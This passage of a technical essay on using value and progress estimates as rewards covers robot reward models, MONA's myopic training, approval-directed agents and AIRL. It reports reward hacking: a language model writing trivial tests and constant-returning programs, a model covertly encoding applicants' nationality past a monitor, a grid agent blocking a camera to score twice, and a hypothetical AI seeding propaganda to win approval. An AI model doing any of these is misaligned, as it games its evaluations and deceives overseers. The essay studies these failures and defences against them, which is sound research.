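|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the red cup on the shelf | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
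| Holds the red cup beside the shelf | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| Puts the blue cup on the shelf | 0.1, 0.6, 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.85 | −0.35 |

Adding up the readings favours hovering. Both remedies rank hovering last, but they also rank the blue-cup run first, because its final image scores 0.95 and the success detector accepts it. Without discounting, the robot can affect the total change only through the last reading, so a final reading that is too low matters as much as one that is too high. If the robot's arm hides the red cup in the final image and the reading falls to 0.6, the correct run earns 0.5, which is less than hovering earns.

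With discounting, earlier errors also affect the total reward, even if they are later corrected. Suppose the estimated number of steps remaining wrongly falls by 8, then rises by 8 ten steps later when the error is corrected. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later penalty is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the robot keeps 8 − 8 × 0.35 = 5.2 of the false gain.

In one of Ghasemipour and colleagues' simulated tasks, two robot arms had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but none of the four camera views showed whether the peg was fully inserted. The researchers added a small bonus whenever the simulator confirmed success, which restored part of the true reward. With that bonus, 5,000 recordings and 2,500 practice episodes gave better results than 10,000 recordings alone. A real robot would need a sensor to confirm success.

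People can also mistake a robot's failure for success. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people judged from video whether a robot hand was grasping an object, and the hand learned to only appear to grasp it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### The progress models of 2026

Robometer is trained on both failures and successes, using more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For successful recordings, the target progress value rises steadily from 0 to 1. Other examples play part of a recording backwards, so the target falls, or pair a recording with the wrong instruction, so the target is 0. The model is also trained to choose the better of two recordings, which makes failed runs useful even when nobody can say how much progress they made.

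Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful runs on unfamiliar robots and scenes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed runs raised it to 0.64. With Robometer as the reward, a real robot's success on one task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With a competing model, RoboReward, success reached 55%. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

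These results show that progress rewards can work very well, but they give little evidence about whether the estimate falls when something goes wrong. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. Annotators marked when each part of the task was complete and when the robot undid it. The table shows how well some of the 27 tested models recognised setbacks between images one second apart. The last column gives results for the usual test, the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful runs.

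| Model | Real setbacks it detected | Reported setbacks that were real | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B, grades from 1 to 5 | 4% | 21% | 0.81 |
| Robometer-4B, progress | 26% | 18% | 0.83 |
| RynnValue-4B, seconds to completion | 51% | 15% | 0.46 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B, signed changes in progress | 27% | 28% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model shown the whole video | 24% | 74% | 0.90 |
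| A clock, with no video | 0% | – | 1.00 |

None of the models detects setbacks reliably. RynnValue, whose output is closest to the number of steps left, detects about half of them, but most of the setbacks it reports didn't happen. The usual test doesn't reveal this weakness because it measures how well a model's output correlates with time in successful runs, and a clock would get a perfect score. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to use as a reward.

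False drops in estimated progress during a run matter less if training adds up undiscounted changes in the estimate, because each drop cancels when the estimate recovers. The final score then matters most, and the strongest models do better on it. When several runs of a task ended with different amounts completed, the run to which GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half the time for a random choice.

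Final scores also miss some problems. More than a third of the single camera views in the benchmark didn't show enough to judge the task fully, and none of the tested models could indicate this. When a view showed nothing of the task, most models that compared pairs of images still estimated that progress had been made.

Reward models can also disagree with people about which of two robot runs is better. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which calls for more data on bad robot behaviour, compared three reward models with people's rankings of real robot runs. The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs in pick-and-place tasks but only 52–62% in tool use, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring method, which added up the rewards for every frame and so could favour longer runs. But that can't explain the paper's individual examples. In one,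 a robot spilled nuts outside the plate, and two of the models kept raising the reward as it poured.

### Training a robot to open the wrong drawer

A reward model that rarely errs on recorded runs may err more often once a robot trains against it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by telling a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and rewarding it with Robometer's success probability at the last of eight images. The simulator, which Robometer couldn't access, recorded which drawer the robot opened. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened only the upper drawer in 14.1%.

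| Reward during training | Change in success, percentage points | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, last image | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, progress minus 1 per step with early ending | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Success according to the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have approved all four rewards. The effect also appeared on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's reward, with 120 trials per condition.

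Penalizing each step doesn't solve the problem, because the robot can then reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early in any way, including with a false success. Knox and Stone rejected constant negative feedback for a similar reason. In 4,464 recorded drawer episodes, the success detector in Robometer's recipe accepted 89% of failures involving the wrong drawer but only 73% of real successes. It also accepted the failures earlier, after an average of 236 steps, compared with 295 for real successes.

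Robometer recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the top drawer and rescored the same images, runs that opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.60. An instruction to pick up a cup reduced both scores to almost 0.

Ranking successes slightly above wrong-drawer failures was not enough to prevent the damage. Suppose training raises the average reward while keeping the policy close to where it started. In the standard mathematical model of such training, the new frequency of each behaviour is proportional to

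old frequency × e^(score/k)

where a smaller k means stronger training. Under weak training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. Before training, successes scored 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Most attempts achieved little and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

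### Checks and repairs

This rule gives developers a test they can run before training. They have the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes by hand or with a simulator, and check whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues tried the test in nine studies. Its predictions were correct in all nine, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube. The test predicted that Robometer would encourage it to stack a decoy of nearly the same colour, and decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. The test can only catch failures that the initial policy already produces and that somebody thought to label.

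Their fix is a program that runs after each simulated attempt. It returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its original place and re-renders the images for Robometer to score. The new images show the upper drawer in its starting position, so opening it further earns little credit. In the stacking task, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. The fix needs a simulator during training, so it can't be used for robots that practise only in the real world.

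Better failure data is a more general remedy. Tian and colleagues showed GVL videos of real failures before it scored new runs, which brought its rankings closer to people's and reduced harmful false positives. Artificial failures are less convincing substitutes because, as Liang, Lin and colleagues point out, a rewound video teaches a model that backward motion is bad, whereas a video of a robot really dropping an object runs forwards. Failures can also show where a policy needs more demonstrations. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), choosing extra demonstrations this way raised average success from 38.0% to 46.2%, compared with 39.6% when they were chosen at random.

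More practice against the same progress estimate can make a robot worse. Ghasemipour and colleagues saw success rates fall when they continued training past the peak, and they call for better rules on when to stop. They also warn that recordings made for imitation contain few failures, so the estimate may be poor in the states where a robot needs to recover.

Developers can also use progress estimates without using them as rewards. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) monitors estimated progress, requests that a person take over when it drops or plateaus, and then trains the policy on the person's corrections. A false reading may cause an unnecessary interruption or a missed one, but the robot gets no reward for producing it. However, the method reacts slowly. A robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the plateau is long enough to trigger a request, which is too late if the first mistake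 can't be undone.

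## Training one step at a time on an overseer's judgement of value

The robots needed a subtraction or a step penalty to stop them hovering near the goal, because their training added up rewards over time. Another way to prevent hovering is to score each action by how promising it looks and use only that score to determine whether the action becomes more likely. The reward is then an estimate of Q*, and the discount factor is 0.

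At a discount factor of 0 the agent simply picks the action with the highest Q*, so with exact scores it behaves optimally. With a discount factor δ above 0, it instead maximises

Q*(s,a) + expected later scores, discounted by δ

The second term counts the future a second time, which is why the agent in square B waited. A very small δ does no harm because, if all scores lie between 0 and 1, the later ones add at most δ/(1 − δ), which can't change the choice when the best action leads by more than that. For a lead of 0.1, any δ below 1/11 is safe. At δ = 0.99, the later scores can add as much as 99.

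In practice an overseer (a person or a model) has to estimate the scores. Some researchers want this arrangement for a different reason, which is that the agent gains nothing from setting up later rewards.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In *Abstract approval-direction* he defines such an agent as one that picks the action its human operator would consider best on reflection, and compares it with an agent that maximises a numerical measure of how good outcomes are. An approval-directed chess player would make the moves its operator rates highest, even if better ones exist. But Christiano expected mistakes to be milder, because a careless operator would get careless behaviour rather than an agent working hard towards the wrong goal.

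Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval": training looks one step ahead, and the overseer looks further. For the first action in an episode, the two kinds of training maximise

ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
MONA: r₁ + approval₁

The overseer gives each action an approval, which is an estimate of how much that action improves the agent's prospects. This requires a small change to the code. The program cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and applies the usual policy gradient update.

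If the approval equals the expected V* of the next state, the immediate reward plus the approval equals Q* in an undiscounted task, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained policy is then optimal. HuRL, which shortens the agent's horizon, uses the same reward at λ = 0, but only as a temporary aid to maximizing a true reward that its designers trust. Farquhar and colleagues expect the measured reward to be faulty and keep the horizon short, so that any foresight has to come from the overseer.

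### Which incentives disappear

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step if it requires a combination of at least two steps. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later exploit the gap it leaves.

In ordinary training, the later reward also reinforces the earlier step. MONA removes this effect, so the agent becomes more likely to disable the sensor only if that step scores well when the agent takes it. The overseer can discourage the step without recognising the plan, as long as the step looks odd and some normal step looks better.

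The paper's Theorem 3.1 makes this precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to a quantity that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, but in MONA they run only through the action's immediate result, task reward and approval.

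The theorem is about what training encourages, which can differ from what the agent does. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an agent trained myopically may still learn to plan ahead when it acts. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with goals of its own could pursue hacks that its training never rewarded. Steps that each look best to the overseer could also add up to a hack by accident, though Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for one.

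### A model that writes its own tests

In the paper's main demonstration, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash takes two turns. It first reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. It then writes a program, which the researchers run against those tests. This imitates a situation in which developers can't fully judge a system's work and depend on the system to help evaluate it.

A frozen copy of the same model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but it isn't instructed to consider how much of the problem the tests cover. This score adds at most 0.1 to the reward. The program earns up to 1 for the fraction of tests it passes and loses 0.002 per character of code. Under ordinary training, easy tests therefore increase the total reward if they raise the pass rate by more than ten percentage points, even if they lose the entire quality score.

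Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward also counted towards the choice of tests.

Both agents made fewer obvious mistakes after 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the agent with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command also made the program eight characters shorter, which raised its reward by 0.016. Later the agent settled on programs that returned a constant. Its measured reward was higher than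 the MONA agent's, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent sorted the list and kept improving. It also tried easy tests during training, but training did not reinforce them.

In episode *43* (Filan, 2025) of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, why the model didn't drift towards easy tests, since a trivial test scores as well as a thorough one if only correctness counts, and is shorter. Lindner replied that a pure correctness score wouldn't push the model either way, so the result would depend on its initial tendencies. He also thought the automatic rater probably favoured comprehensive tests a little despite its instructions. The team had not run the experiment with a score for correctness alone.

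The contrast between the methods still holds because both used the same rater. But MONA only removed the incentive to write bad tests, so the incentive to write good ones had to come from elsewhere. It probably came partly from the rater's unintended preference for thoroughness, and training with a different rater might have produced mediocre tests.

In the paper's other two experiments, ordinary training taught a model to covertly encode loan applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries and taught a grid-world agent to block a camera so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both behaviors.

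### Mistakes within one judgement

MONA does not prevent a model from fooling the overseer with a single action. In the second turn of the coding task, models sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test input and printed the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with the length penalty. A chatbot can also earn a high rating in a single reply by flattering its user with agreement.

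Filan described a subtler version, which he credits to Ngo. An AI system is writing a book, and the overseer judges its opening paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. The imagined book is propaganda for AI, but the overseer either is persuaded by it or notices only that it would sell. The overseer therefore gives the paragraph a high score, and training reinforces the first step of a bad long-term plan, even though the agent never receives a later reward.

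This objection applies to any use of estimated value as reward, and setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't resolve it. In defence of the approach, Lindner told Filan that he was much more worried about multi-step hacks than single-step ones. His reasons were that an agent with ten steps has many more ways to mislead an overseer than an agent with one, and that it can move into situations people don't understand, where they have little to rely on except the measured reward.

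How much this helps depends on the size of a step. A step could be a click, a reply or a week's work, and MONA doesn't limit what happens within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps no larger than they can evaluate accurately, but admit that for a strongly superhuman system this limit could be both tight and unknown.

### The limits of the overseer's foresight

An overseer can be useful even with imperfect foresight. Suppose the overseer scores each action by the value of the next state under the overseer's own policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on this approval does at least as well as the overseer from every state. The agent chooses the step that would be best if the overseer's policy were followed afterwards. Because it chooses this way again at every later decision, it does at least as well as it would by switching to the overseer's policy.

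An agent trained this way can still fall well short of the best policy. In the two-step task with states b and c, an overseer who judges by the values of the policy μ sends the agent to c. The agent earns 2/3 there, more than the overseer's 0 but less than the 1 available through b, because the overseer undervalued b.

Farquhar and colleagues use AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example of what such an agent would miss. Experts first took the move, played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would have rated it poorly. In Go, missing such moves would have no compensating benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. MONA makes sense where the measured reward may be wrong, since people then can't tell whether a baffling plan is brilliant or exploits an error in the reward. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues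 thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

The agent in the two-step task could find the better route if the overseer watched it act in both states and revised the values. The overseer would then value state b at 1, and the agent would go there next time. Repeating this process is a standard way to find an optimal policy. But the overseer's judgements would then depend on what the agent had achieved, which can bring back the old incentive.

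### When the overseer sees the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | What can earn it |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Plans the overseer understands |
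| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Plans the predictor foresees, including hacks |
| Finishes the task from that point and checks the result | Hacks the overseer completes without noticing |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

The main experiments used the second kind. The researchers returned to the loan task to test one that depends on outcomes. The model summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone, and a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The task is built so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicts it only 70% of the time.

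This time a frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the resulting reward served as approval for the summary. The agent in training could no longer cooperate with its later self, but it learned to signal nationality through positive or negative wording, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. A discount factor of 0 did not prevent this, because the approval made the later reward part of the first step's reward.

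Reasoning-step scores estimated from sampled continuations have the same structure, and MONA excludes them. They suit mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. But they are riskier when a model can manipulate the final reward, because an accurate forecast of that reward includes any reward the model would get by manipulation.

Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies already resembles MONA, as long as the raters see only the reply and not its consequences. This kind of training can be read as greedy use of an advantage function.

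### Replacing exact approval with a learned judge

The camera world allows a cleaner test of value as reward because the researchers could compute the approval from a correct value function. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects the box going in. The agent can push in two boxes if it blocks the camera first. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the results released by Farquhar and colleagues and built on their code.

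| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are the original results, so they confirm what the published data contain but are not an independent replication. For the last row, which is new, Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

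Training with the learned judge produced no hacking but also very little useful behaviour. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. Longer training might improve the agent or lead it to hack, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether a learned judge keeps MONA's protection against hacking.

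Farquhar and colleagues had degraded the exact approval in a more controlled way, by adding random noise. The agent then had to look more than one step ahead to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it performed well without hacking. Very noisy approval was worse than no approval at preventing hacks. In a separate test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the habit. MONA therefore changes which behavior training reinforces, in addition to keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

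### Counting value once, at the end of a short segment

Between one step and a whole episode there is a middle course. The agent collects the ordinary reward for n steps, and the value of the state it has reached is added once:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(state after n steps)

This is the bootstrapped return used earlier to describe how people might judge a clip, but here it is used for training. If V is exactly V*, the best achievable total equals V* of the starting state for any n, because the formula is the Bellman equation applied n times. The agent therefore no longer gains by waiting. In square B with ten-step segments, an agent that waits throughout gets 0.9¹⁰ × 1, or about 0.35, and one that enters G at once gets 1. If the reward at each of the ten steps were V*, the waiting agent would get about 6.5.

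The longer the segment, the less the result depends on the value estimate V at its end. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error in V is multiplied by 0.9 after one step and by 0.35 after ten. Longer segments rely more on rewards the agent has collected, which is an advantage if those rewards are right and a danger if the agent can tamper with them.

Farquhar and colleagues propose a version of this for MONA, in which approval arrives only after the last step of the horizon. In the camera world, a longer horizon generally helped the agent finish the task but also made hacking more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the horizon could be longer before the agent learned to hack. However, a designer would rarely know how many steps the shortest hack takes. A longer horizon also doesn't always improve performance. The paper includes a small task in which an agent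 that looks one step ahead earns 91, the maximum, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

Developers of image generators have a more practical reason to use value at the end of a segment. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, but a reward model can score only the finished picture. *Value-as-Return* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) first trains an evaluator to predict from a half-finished, noisy image how good the final picture will be. The generator then produces several alternatives for a short stretch of the process, and the return for each is the evaluator's prediction at the end of that stretch. The method does not add up predictions from successive steps, so a promising intermediate image is rewarded only once.

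Sun and colleagues prove that, with a large enough model, the method changes the probability of each image by the same exponential rule that predicted which robot failures would spread. Images that the reward model overrates therefore also become more common. They report that the method scored higher than earlier ones with both people and automatic measures, and took the least time to train of the methods compared. These results support counting value once as an efficient way to train. They have little bearing on MONA's purpose, because an image generator has no sensor to block and no tests to write while it makes a picture.

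The predictions are a weak point. In *VaRL* (2026), a standard value estimator given half-finished images explained only about 40% of the variation in the final reward. Predictions were much better when a second model completed the image and the reward model scored the result. This is practical for images, but it amounts to showing the overseer a simulated outcome, which MONA avoids.

Estimates can also go out of date. *VARD* (2025) trains a value function for the current generator and has to keep retraining it, because each update to the generator makes the function less accurate. The optimal value does not change when the generator does, but an estimate of it may still be poor for kinds of images that the evaluator never saw in training.

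## When the environment changes after the reward is fixed

The optimal value function stays correct while an agent trains, but it goes out of date when the environment changes. The Bellman equation shows why:

V*(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′)]

Only R expresses what the designer wants. The probabilities P describe how the environment responds, and γ sets how much less later rewards count. Because the maximum applies again inside V*(s′), V* is calculated as if the agent will act optimally from then on. A reward function made from V* has all of this built in, so it can become wrong when the environment, the discount factor or the agent's later behaviour changes, even if the designer still wants the same thing.

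### A locked door

A robot starts in a hall, H. A door leads straight to the goal, G, and a one-way corridor leads there through two squares, C1 and C2. The robot receives a reward of 1 in G, where the episode ends, and 0 everywhere else. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. As in the three-state world, the reward is attached to the state, so a state's value includes its own reward.

V* is 1 at G, and working backwards gives 0.9 at C2 and 0.81 at C1. From the hall, taking the door has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and entering the corridor has a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. So V*(H) is 0.9, and entering the corridor has an advantage of −0.171. Every other action has an advantage of 0.

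An engineer stores these advantages as the reward for each state and action. Then somebody locks the door, so pushing it leaves the robot in the hall. The table compares the robot's returns under three reward functions.

| Reward after the door is locked | Return from pushing forever | Return from taking the corridor | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored advantage | 0 | −0.171 | Push forever |
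| True reward | 0 | 0.729 | Take the corridor |
| True reward plus discounted change in the old V* | −0.9 | −0.171 | Take the corridor |

The stored advantage still gives pushing the door the highest reward, so the robot pushes forever and earns no true reward, even with more training. With the true reward, the robot can learn that the door no longer leads anywhere and find the other route.

The last row uses the same outdated values, but as a potential. While the door was open, this reward equaled the stored advantage at every step. The two now differ because the stored advantage depends on the action the robot chose, while the shaping term depends on the state it reached. A push that leaves the robot in the hall earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. The return from taking the corridor is 0.729 higher than the return from pushing, as it is under the true reward. The old potential can still slow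 learning, because the first push is penalized less than the first step into the corridor.

Knox and colleagues' theorem about using the advantage as a reward explains why the first row fails completely. The theorem holds for any transition probabilities, so the old best actions remain optimal under the stored reward no matter how the environment changes.

The theorem also allows the agent to train with any discount factor, which has a similar drawback. Suppose the locked hall has another exit, one step away, that gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode, and the engineer recalculates the advantages for this hall. At γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.729 and the exit 0.54, so the exit has an advantage of −0.189. If the designer later decides that speed matters more and lowers γ to 0.5, the exit becomes the better choice, at 0.3 compared with 0.125. But the robot still takes the corridor,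 because the corridor is optimal under the stored rewards at every discount factor.

These advantages also assume that the robot steers well. If it crashes in the corridor half the time, and a crash ends the episode without reward, the corridor is worth only about 0.36 at the original discount factor. The exit would then be better, but the stored reward still sends the robot down the corridor.

### How a learned reward absorbs the advantage

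Inverse reinforcement learning infers an expert's reward function from demonstrations. An agent could use this reward to work out what to do in a new environment, which is one reason to learn a reward instead of copying the expert's behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) showed in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this can fail because the learned reward may be the expert's advantage function.

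Their method, AIRL, trains an agent and a classifier together. The classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent:

D(s,a) = e^f(s,a) / (e^f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and f is the function the classifier learns. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, so the agent maximises f plus a bonus for varying its actions. When the agent behaves just like the expert, the best classifier does no better than chance, and D is ½ everywhere. Then f(s,a) is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking action a in state s. In reinforcement learning with this bonus, that logarithm is also the optimal advantage.

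Suppose the expert in the hall chose the open door 95% of the time and the corridor 5%. The learned rewards are log 0.95 (about −0.05) for the door and log 0.05 (about −3) for the corridor. An agent trained on these rewards after the door is locked still chooses the door 95% of the time. With these rewards and the same bonus, copying the expert's old choices is optimal in any environment with the same states and actions.

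### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the state, and h acts as a potential. After training, the designer keeps g as the reward and discards h. If the split works, g is the true reward plus a constant, and h is V* plus a constant.

Their theorem guarantees this under four conditions:

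- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action has a certain outcome.
- Training finds the optimal f.
- The environment links all its states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state, and chains of such links count too.

The proof sets f equal to the advantage, r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s). It then uses the links between states to separate the terms that depend on s from those that depend on s′.

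The links matter, for example, on a chessboard where every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour. All the squares it can reach in one move have the same colour, so no black square is linked to a white one. If the potential is 0 on black and 1 on white, and γ = 0.9, shaping adds 0.9 on every black square and −1 on every white one. These additions depend only on the state, so g could contain them. They do no harm while the agent has to keep moving, but if it later becomes able to stay put, it can wait on a black square and collect the extra 0.9 at every step.

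A more general theorem in the paper drops the requirement that actions have deterministic outcomes, but the proof fails without that requirement. Suppose two actions both send the agent to a random state, with the same probabilities. All states are then linked, but the expert has no reason to prefer either action, so its choices are compatible with any reward that depends only on the state.

The paper also argues that only a state reward can remain correct under every change of dynamics. In its example, one action leads to a good state and another to a bad one. The learned reward is higher for the first action, but then the environment swaps the effects of the two actions. The agent now visits the bad state repeatedly, which is worse than pushing at a locked door. The argument holds for rewards that depend on the state and action, but it does not account for potential-based terms calculated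 from the state the agent actually reaches. Those terms also remained correct after the change in the locked-door example.

### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and four actions. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward up to a constant, and remained optimal when they changed the transition probabilities. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage and did only slightly better than acting at random in the changed environment.

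They then tried two continuous tasks. In the first, an agent learned a reward from demonstrations in a maze where it had to pass a wall on its left side, and the test maze required it to pass on the right. In the second, the demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, and for the test they shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both cases, they trained a new policy on the learned reward in the changed environment. The table shows Fu and colleagues' average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

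| What the agent used in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, reward depends only on the state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from the expert, no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, agents trained on the state reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, while agents trained on the reward that included actions followed the old path, which was now blocked. The ant trained on the state reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, but scored much lower than with the true reward. With the other two methods, it didn't move forwards at all.

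Making the reward depend only on the state was not enough by itself. With a state-only reward, an older method that evaluates whole episodes instead of single steps still scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant, because it had barely learned the original tasks. AIRL also used a linear function for g in these experiments, which may have helped by limiting how much of the value function the reward could represent.

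Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 when the reward could also depend on the action. A state-only reward can't encode preferences about the actions themselves, such as using less energy.

### What data from one environment can establish

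Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policies of a single environment unchanged. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state such that, for every state and action,

E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

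with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Ψ is the optimal value function for the new reward. If Ψ is 0 everywhere, for example, the optimal actions must earn 0 on average and all others must earn less. While the door is open, a reward of −0.171 for entering the corridor is therefore as good as −5. So even a complete description of the expert's optimal behaviour says little about the reward.

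Far fewer changes to the reward are safe in every environment. The shaping theorem allows only positive scaling and potential-based shaping, and the shaping must use the agent's current discount factor and the state it actually reaches.

Even exact knowledge of Q* doesn't identify the true reward if the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose a jump across a gap succeeds half the time, and the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A learned reward of 0 for success and 1 for failure has the same average, 0.5, so it gives the same Q* if the values of the next states stay the same. When better legs raise the success rate to 90%, the average true reward rises to 0.9, but the average learned reward falls to 0.1.

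Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unlimited. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose outcomes have changed, some reward function fits Q* in the old environment and gives exactly those averages in the new one. The same is true for any data we could calculate from Q*, including optimal behaviour. When the door was open, pushing it never left the agent in the hall, so any reward for that outcome fits the data.

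The result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, Q* determines it uniquely. In theory, unlimited comparisons between clips also determine the reward of every step that is possible in the old environment, provided that people choose by partial return with the usual logistic noise and can compare even a single step with an empty clip. If people judge by regret instead, the learner again recovers the advantage.

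### Recovering the reward from V*

A designer who has only V* can sometimes recover the reward from it. If the reward depends only on the state, the Bellman equation rearranges to

R(s) = V*(s) − γ × max over actions a of Σ P(s′|s,a)V*(s′)

The reward is the value of the state minus the highest discounted value the agent can expect next. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that for known dynamics and a known discount factor below 1, two different state rewards cannot have the same V*. His proof uses a policy that takes the action with the highest expected next value in each state. This policy is optimal because all actions in a state earn the same reward. If T is the transition matrix under that policy, then R = (I − γT)V*, where I is the identity matrix.

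In the hall with the open door, the formula gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 at H, 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 at C1 and 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 at C2. No state follows G, so the reward there is 1. This is the true reward, and a robot that trains on it after the door is locked takes the corridor.

The calculation has to use the environment in which V* was correct. Suppose the engineer has the old values but only a current map, on which the door is locked. Staying in the hall then appears to give the best next value, 0.9, so the formula gives the hall a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09. This small error keeps the robot at the door, because pushing forever now returns 0.9, while taking the corridor returns 0.09 + 0.729 = 0.819.

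A wrong discount factor leaves some of the value in the reward. If the engineer uses 0.8 instead of 0.9, each state's reward is too high by a tenth of the best next value. In the locked hall, pushing then has a return of 1 and leaving has a return of 0.991, so the robot stays. With a discount factor of 0, the formula subtracts nothing, so the reward it produces is V* itself.

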